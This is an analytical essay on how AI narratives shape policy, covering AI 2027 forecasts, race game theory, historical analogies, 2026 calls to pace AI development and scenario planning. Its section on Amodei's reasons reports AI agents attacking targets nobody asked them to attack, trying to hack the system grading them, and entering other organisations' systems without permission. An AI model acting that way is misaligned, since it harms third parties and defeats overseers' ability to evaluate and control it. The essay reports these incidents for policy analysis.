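When participants saw two competing stories, their average choice usually fell between the choices they made after seeing each one alone. In a follow-up, 92% gave both stories some probability. This counts against the idea that the public simply picks the most hopeful story, and it fits poorly with Conviction Narrative Theory (CNT), which says that people imagine one future at a time. However, the problems were abstract, and nobody's career or country was at stake.

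A false story can also spread without anyone intending to deceive. When Charles and Kendall asked participants to study the data and write advice for later participants, about half of the advice implied a causal link that did not exist. Some of it led recipients into the same mistakes.

### Two texts about AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) both came from former OpenAI employees and predicted when major developments in AI would happen. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computers and power stations.

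Companies are building data centres much as he wanted, and the four biggest spenders may together spend a trillion dollars in 2027. He also predicted that Beijing would pool China's computing power for an AGI project, which it has not yet done. The date he predicted for AGI is still a year away.

*AI 2027* began with a forecaster whose earlier predictions had largely held up. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post imagining AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel.

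The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It describes AI taking over all programming at a leading company and then advancing to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on trends, wargames and comments from experts, then scrapped it and started again. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which developers slow down. The authors said they were trying to predict events accurately and were not recommending either course.

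Many readers took a simpler forecast from the title "AI 2027" than the authors intended. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year or not at all, and her median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The title is easier to repeat than this distinction, and the amount of detail in the scenario may also have made it seem more probable than it was.

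The authors have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected press reports about how much they had changed their minds. The next month, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that speed, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, the authors raised their estimate of the speed to about 75%.

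Their expected dates moved closer again during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly closer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". The method relied on the length of tasks AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to replacing a programmer.

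On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive that year, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

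The authors changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI had made research about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure, a forecast that looked too fast in February looked slightly slow in November. The revision depends heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The authors also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

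These revisions are ordinary Bayesian updating. The public story has changed less, because people who read the scenario in 2025 and then lost interest still know only the original version, and few people will pass on a correction about medians.

### From authors to officials

In May 2025, less than two months after *AI 2027* appeared, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Podcasts have also kept specialists discussing the scenario. In August 2026, AXRP's *50* (2026) covered its forecasts, two endings and reception in an interview with co-author Eli Lifland.

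Vance's remark shows that he knew of the scenario, but not that it persuaded him. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for fewer regulations and faster construction, a course closer to the scenario's "race" ending than to its "slowdown". Someone who already believed in the race could have finished *AI 2027* more determined to win it.

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that the film gave Biden more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already concerned, so the film may have made the danger more vivid without changing what he did.

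Officials sometimes repeat a text almost word for word, which makes it easier to trace. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a statement that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They also say that the organisation helped to draft SB 1047, the California safety bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed. A politician risks little by repeating a warning, so the bill is stronger evidence that the story had influenced lawmakers, although the veto shows that its influence was limited.

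People can carry a story into government by going to work there. Besides Jason Matheny, the WIRED report on the origins of the chip controls named Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers in the White House. Transformer describes the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Unlike essayists, fellows could explain AI to busy officials every day. But we can't tell from where they worked what they advised or whether anyone listened.

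Investors have similar connections to the Trump administration. Before joining it, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. Vance once worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Technology companies can also buy advertising to reach the government. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in which he told the president that America "must win the AI war".

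All these connections could mean that advisers persuaded presidents, or that presidents hired advisers who already agreed with them. Flynn and Sastry could partly separate the two explanations for companies by studying chief executives who left because of illness, death or retirement, but nobody has a comparable test for the White House.

The change of government in January 2025 suggests that hiring matters at least as much as persuasion. Biden's senior officials had come to fear that China would reach AGI first. Within months, the White House had advisers who dismissed the idea that AGI was close and wanted to sell chips abroad. In Shiller's model, a story loses ground when the people telling it lose interest, but this one lost ground in the White House because officials who still believed it were replaced.

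## Why do these bets persist, and what made some leaders change course in 2026?

A government can drop a story by replacing the officials who believe it, as the White House did in January 2025. People who stay in their jobs find it harder to drop a story, because they have usually made commitments based on it by the time they see evidence against it. "Lock-in" means that such commitments keep people acting on a story despite contrary evidence. For AI, the most important commitments are money, careers and institutions, public promises, and the responses of rivals.

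### Money, careers and promises

Suppose a company starts building a $10 billion data centre because it expects $20 billion in revenue. After spending $8 billion, it cuts its forecast to $5 billion. Had it known this at the start, it would have built nothing. But finishing costs another $2 billion and brings in $5 billion, so it should finish, even though nobody still believes the original story. Long contracts have a similar effect, because a company that cancels may still have to pay. Alphabet's $924 billion of committed purchases will therefore be hard to reverse, whatever its executives come to think about AI.

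Executives may also carry on when they should stop. If finishing cost $6 billion, the company would lose another billion by going on, but whoever approved the first $8 billion would have to explain the waste if it stopped. Treating money that is already gone as a reason to spend more is called the sunk-cost fallacy. Outsiders who don't know the remaining cost can't tell whether executives are making this mistake or sensibly finishing the project.

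Career moves help lock in a story by changing who works at a company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Resignations like this make doubts public, but they also leave fewer doubters inside the company.

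Recruitment has a similar effect. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. He thinks this pushes rivals to copy those practices. Recruiting this way also fills Anthropic with people who joined because of its founding story and would have reason to feel cheated if the company gave that story up.

Public promises make it harder for leaders to change their minds. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Donald Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Companies make promises to investors too. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once people have bought shares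 because of that valuation, Anthropic will find it harder to act on the warning if doing so means giving up growth.

Leaders can depart from a promise by presenting a new course as a continuation of the old one. When Amodei called for slower development, he described it as a way to strengthen the "race to the top" on safety that he had long advocated, so he did not have to say that he had been wrong to build advanced AI.

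### When the rival responds

A story can also become entrenched because a rival reacts to it. In a simple example, two developers each decide whether to race or show restraint. The numbers are one developer's payoffs in each case, and the other has the same choices and payoffs.

| | The rival is restrained | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both are restrained, but restraint is a disaster for a developer whose rival races. If *r* is the chance that the rival is restrained, the expected payoffs are:

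- restraint: 4 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 4r
- racing: 3 × r + 2 × (1 − r) = 2 + r

Restraint is better than racing when 4*r* is greater than 2 + *r*, or when *r* exceeds 2/3. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. If a story about a ruthless rival lowers *r* to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. If both developers hear such a story about each other, both will race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that the story was right, so neither can discover the mistake by watching its rival.

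Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3r, which is greater than 4r for any possible *r*. A developer should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so no reassurance about the rival would change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The claim that the first to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage is a claim that racing alone has a large payoff. A higher payoff can discourage restraint well before it reaches 5. At 3.5, restraint is best only if *r* exceeds 80%.

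Evidence of danger has the opposite effect. A disaster would hurt both developers, so suppose it takes one point off every outcome in which anyone races. With the original payoffs, the chance that the other developer will hold back now has to be only 1/2, rather than 2/3, for restraint to be the better choice. But if racing alone would otherwise be worth 5, racing is still best after losing one point. It takes a two-point loss to bring the threshold back down to 2/3. Two leaders who accept the same evidence about danger may therefore choose differently because they disagree about the prize.

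The payoffs are invented, and real developers can choose many speeds between racing and restraint. They also choose repeatedly, so one can slow down a little and see whether the other follows.

### The German bomb

Fear of a rival started the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

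In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of a leading German nuclear physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. The Americans continued their own bomb project after this finding, and after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. They tested their first bomb on 16 July.

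Money and careers seem to have helped keep the Manhattan Project going. On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memo that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues agreed the work should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand. Others, he wrote, were curious whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

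That last reason makes this an impure case of lock-in, because the project's leaders already had another reason to continue when the original one no longer held. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan.

AI differs from the Manhattan Project in one way that makes the comparison less alarming and two that make it more so. The Manhattan Project was secret, so few people could object, whereas more than a thousand AI employees have signed a public statement. But the Alsos mission could read captured German files and question captured scientists, and nobody will get comparable proof of the Chinese government's intentions. AI companies also have paying customers, so they would have a reason to keep building even if the rivalry with China ended.

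### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. A panel of advisers warned President Dwight Eisenhower of the danger that November in the Gaither Report. John F. Kennedy took up the "missile gap" in a Senate speech in August 1958 and in his 1960 presidential campaign.

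The missile gap did not exist, as Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing in February 1961, less than three weeks after Kennedy took office. In June, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By 21 September, after studying more satellite photographs, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61.

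The United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara admitted that the country had more nuclear weapons than it would have needed if it had known Soviet plans accurately. He described how each side's preparations provoke the other's, as happens with the two developers in the game. Still, evidence may have limited the build-up, since the Air Force had wanted several times as many missiles.

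American officials could correct their mistake about the missile gap because satellites can photograph launchers. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the pictures won't show how capable the models inside are or whether their owner is trying to build AGI. Believers in the missile gap were also wrong about how many weapons the Soviet Union had, while much of the argument about China concerns what its government wants. Finally, a government that misjudges its rival and so builds too much AI could lose more than money, since the AI might start acting on its own, which nobody feared from extra Minuteman missiles.

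### A request for tools

The events of 2026 test how firmly the race story had locked in. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* with 1,134 signatures. A later version lists 1,171, and the number kept growing. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wanted the US government's help with tools for pacing AI because society might need "the option to buy time".

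Some headlines made this sound more drastic. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote under a headline about insiders wanting "a way to slow AI down", but explained that the letter did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have missed the difference between wanting the ability to slow AI down and wanting to slow it down now.

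Some signatories did want to use them. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow what he described as a "deadly race", and said that no one was willing to stop alone. People would say this if they thought they were in the game with a low *r*. The tools they asked for, such as ways to check what a rival is doing, would give each side better grounds for trusting the other. But if the prize for racing alone is large enough, each side would race even if it trusted the other to stop, so inspection would have to come with penalties.

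### Amodei's reasons

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason, he said, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance.

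That incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests.

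He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so they could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training.

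Before making this proposal, Amodei had written in June that early government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology, and in July he had signed the employees' statement. OpenAI was moving in the same direction. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told staff that the company was prepared to slow down if its competitors did too. InternetUA's *OpenAI готова загальмувати розвиток ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that Altman had discussed the idea with the White House in July.

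Elon Musk responded to the essay with "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman also supported the essay and said that putting safety first would be worth the sacrifice.

Offering to slow down if the other side does makes sense when both sides prefer mutual restraint, because the offer raises each side's estimate of *r*. The offer is worth little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by making it and then racing. Even if the companies are sincere, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) points out.

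### Washington and Beijing

Neither government welcomed the essay. Trump dismissed the warnings the next day, though he also spoke of putting "guardrails" in place. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He also accepted the need for guardrails, but said losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

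Officials in Beijing objected to what the essay asked of Washington. Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that countries should not use AI governance to lock in their existing advantages.

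Chinese officials have an interest in saying this, but the objection is reasonable. A country that offers to slow down while trying to cut off its rival's chips is proposing to restrain itself voluntarily while coming close to forcing restraint on its rival. Amodei could answer that a larger lead makes restraint safer for the country that goes first. In the game, if the payoff for showing restraint while the rival races were 1 instead of 0, a country would need only a 50% chance of its restraint being matched to make restraint worthwhile. The same chip controls could therefore make Americans more willing to slow down and the Chinese less willing.

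Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", and the two governments set up a channel to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two days later, Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said he would rather not combine efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*.

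At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi again urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). By the next day, Trump was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear (*Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). He spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

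These positions conflict less than they seem to. Trump had been willing to talk about guardrails since September, and a private arrangement with Xi would not necessarily bind American companies as a global treaty might. The change by November was the word "joint". This is a shift from refusing to cooperate with China, but a small one until the two governments agree on what the guardrails are.

### From the accord to the audit deadlines

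On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The one-page document also calls for independent oversight by boards.

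Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and sets no limit on how fast anyone may improve a model. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Whether the audits matter will depend on those standards and on what happens to a company that fails.

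Public opinion gave Trump a reason to act before the congressional elections on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A voluntary accord let him respond to those concerns without giving up the AI race.

### What the companies did

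Some companies say they changed their conduct as well as their words. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards. A launch delay needn't slow the training of the next model, but OpenAI also said that it had slowed some of its work on models and stopped certain internal training runs for safety reasons, according to InternetUA. In November Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

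Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. They don't slow development, but outsiders would find it very hard to verify a slowdown without them. A company that stops one training run can give the same chips to another, so a delay to one model doesn't show that the company as a whole has slowed down. Evaluators with an employee's access could see where the computing power went.

There is no comparable sign that anyone is spending less. The four largest builders of data centres raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would spare it some pressure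 from shareholders, but it would still have the new money from private investors.

Spending is a harsh test over three months, because companies signed many of their contracts long before September. They could also spend heavily on computers but use more of them for safety research or serving customers. A better measure would be how much computing power each company devotes to training more capable models, compared with what it had planned before September.

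### Evidence, interest or a new story

The simplest explanation for the leaders' change of course is that new evidence undermined the old story. This fits the timing, since Amodei cited developments from the previous few months. It also fits his gradual shift from asking governments to act in June to asking for brakes in July and a slowdown in September. Someone who had treated one story as certain would probably have switched more suddenly. The Hugging Face incident provided this kind of evidence by showing agents doing together what people had previously only warned about.

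But evidence had not always been enough to make leaders change course. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A public incident may have had more effect than private warnings because it was more vivid or because it threatened the company's reputation. Trump heard the same warnings as Amodei and compared them to a hoax.

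Commercial interest could also explain the change. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company may gain from rules that keep its rivals behind. Karpf argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

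This account does not easily explain the support of Altman and Musk, whose companies had less reason to preserve Anthropic's lead. They might have hoped that a slowdown would let them catch up. But if self-interest can explain support from both the leader and its pursuers, it could explain almost anyone's. A decision that went against a company's interests would be better evidence of its motives. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and a long delay in training while competitors continued would be good evidence that he means it.

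The third possibility is that a new story replaced part of the old one. Amodei now describes a dangerous stretch of a journey that people can survive if they slow down enough to steer. His view of China has hardly changed. In an earlier paper imagining two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies "must lead" in AI. In September, Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to preserve the American lead. In November, he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

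This account describes what changed better than the other two do, though new evidence probably explains why it changed in 2026. During the Manhattan Project, the Americans learned in 1944 that their rival was not close to a bomb, but they kept building. By contrast, Amodei's belief about the rival did not change in 2026, but he became more afraid of the technology itself and wanted to build more slowly.

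The belief Amodei still holds limits how much he can slow down. If the American lead is six months and China continues at full speed, American companies could slow down by at most six months before losing first place. Amodei thinks they need an extra year or two. The remaining six to 18 months would have to come from an agreement with China or from restrictions that put it further behind.

Amodei has defended his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous less than any other part of his story. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model would not by itself give China military control over anyone, since factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still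 control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

If a Chinese company caught up with the American ones, a leader who held both of Amodei's beliefs would have to choose which one to act on. Fear of losing control would be a reason to slow down further, but fear of China would be a reason to speed up.

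## Does scenario planning lead to better decisions?

A leader who fears both Chinese AI and uncontrollable AI may have to choose quickly which fear to act on. Scenario planning is a way to work through such choices beforehand. Planners write several different, internally consistent futures and ask how each option would turn out in every one. Lang and Ramírez (2024) observe in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* that business leaders tend to work with a single, unstated view of the future. Writing down alternatives at least forces them to notice it.

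Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s. Other companies became interested after Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), says that 38% of America's thousand largest companies reported using scenarios by 1981. They found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgment, all on students.

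### The procedure

Planners start by choosing a decision to examine. Suppose a government has to decide how fast its companies may develop frontier AI. It could let them go at full speed, halt them unilaterally, or develop inspections and other tools that would let developers slow down together later.

Next, the planners look for the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. Two obvious ones are whether a rival country is racing to AGI and whether advanced AI will be hard to control. These should be things the government can't settle itself, because if the futures differ only in what the government does, the planners have already assumed what its policy will achieve.

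They then combine the uncertainties into contrasting futures. Two yes-or-no questions give four futures, but the planners might merge the two in which the rival isn't racing, assuming there would be time to solve any control problems. They write each future as a story, with causes and a sequence of events, so that people can imagine living in it.

The planners test every option in every future and choose signs to watch for. If the rival's government started pooling its companies' chips, for instance, that would suggest it was racing. More incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face would suggest that AI was hard to control.

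### Choosing the smallest regret

To compare the options, the planners could score each one from 0 to 100 in each future. These scores are invented.

| | Rival racing, AI hard to control | Rival racing, AI easy to control | Rival not racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| **Build the capacity to pace** | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| **Unilateral halt** | 30 | 20 | 75 |

No option is best in every future. One way to choose is to work out each option's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score in the same future. In the first future, the best score is 40 and full speed scores 10, so full speed has a regret of 30.

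| | Rival racing, AI hard to control | Rival racing, AI easy to control | Rival not racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| **Build the capacity to pace** | 0 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| **Unilateral halt** | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An official who wants to minimize her largest possible regret should build the capacity to pace. Her rule is attractive under radical uncertainty because it doesn't require any probabilities.

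But she does need a list of futures. Suppose a colleague persuades her to drop the first one because it sounds like science fiction. The largest regret for full speed falls from 30 to 5, while those for the other options stay at 20 and 60, so she would now choose full speed even though no score has changed. Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore determine the decision, even while being honest about each one.

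The rule's choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes merging the country's AI programme with its rival's, which would score 0, 10 and 95 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 70, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score in the third future from 75 to 95, which raises pacing's largest regret to 35. Full speed's largest regret stays at 30, so full speed wins. It seems wrong that a proposal everyone rejects should settle the choice between two others, and decision theorists have long criticised the rule for this.

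They also object that it ignores how likely each future is. The official would get the same answer whether she gave the first future a 1% chance or a 60% chance. She can bring the odds back in without committing herself to a figure, by asking how likely the first future would have to be to change her choice. Call its chance *p*, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores are:

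- full speed: 10p + 75(1 − p)
- building the capacity to pace: 40p + 60(1 − p)

These are equal when *p* is 1/3. An official who puts *p* at 5% and one who puts it at 25% disagree, but by this calculation both should choose full speed. If one puts it at 25% and the other at 50%, their disagreement affects the decision, so it is worth discussing.

Robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, does something similar on a much larger scale. Analysts run a plan through thousands of computer-generated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the plan or ask how plausible those conditions are. The method suits problems such as managing a river, where engineers have decent models of rainfall and water demand. Nobody has a comparable model of a race to AGI, and thousands of simulated futures could all share one wrong assumption.

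### Caring about the outcome and staying in doubt

CNT suggests that writing down several possible futures isn't enough to improve decisions. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett (2021), in *Selecting futures*, argue that any plan with an uncertain outcome should give people mixed feelings. People who can't tolerate those feelings will attend to the future they like and ignore the others, however many they are shown. For scenarios to help, people have to stay in doubt and still be willing to act. They also have to care how things turn out, because an official with nothing at stake can consider five futures without discomfort and then return to her original plan.

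Their main example is Nokia, which lost the mobile phone market to Apple and Samsung. Interviews with its managers revealed that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their bosses and colleagues and so kept bad news to themselves. The senior managers knew analytically that they should question their strategy, but one recalled that "no one on an emotional level wanted to think about it right away". Nokia's leaders started considering a much wider range of futures as part of an effort to change how they talked and listened to one another, and in 2013 the company gave up making phones.

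The British government's pandemic planning is a second example. Officials ranked a pandemic as the top risk on the National Risk Register but were still not prepared for one, because their plans relied on buying protective equipment and vaccine manufacturing capacity once they were needed. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett also warn that when people in an organisation calm their worries by promising a later review, the review can become a formality. Checking the signs that planners choose to watch for could easily become a formality too.

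They advise asking of any strategy, "where is the ambivalence?" A company whose documents contain no mixed feelings may be stuck in a single story. The question is a good one, but the article presents a theory without new data. Most of its cases are failures that people explained afterwards, and we don't hear about companies that suppressed their doubts and prospered.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful scenario exercise with an unsuccessful one, in which a senior team used various defences to avoid both facing its uncertainties and making a decision. Two cases are too few to establish why one exercise succeeded and the other failed.

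### Experiments on students and experts

Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writing about scenarios explains how to produce them and asserts that they work, but rarely offers robust evidence.

Schoemaker was one of the first people to run experiments on scenario planning, in 1993. He asked MBA students to forecast strategic issues of their own choosing, such as a company's profit margin, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less confident. Schoemaker thought that scenarios counteract overconfidence through another bias. People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story, sometimes even judging it more probable than one of its own parts (the "conjunction fallacy"), and this makes them take unfamiliar futures more seriously.

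In 1996, however, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their long-range forecasts, on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate, than students who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues note that Kuhn and Sniezek, unlike Schoemaker, had a control group. But Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented in a different way. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved students' ratings of the quality of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

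Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like those who make policy. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. Participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each gave an opinion of every investment beforehand, then received one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. They spent the morning with others who had the same scenario, dividing 100 points among the investments and vetoing any that would be wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and discussed which investments were useful in most of them and wasteful in none.

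The first two workshops gave no evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence. More than half of the experts' judgments changed, but their overall confidence did not. In the second workshop, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

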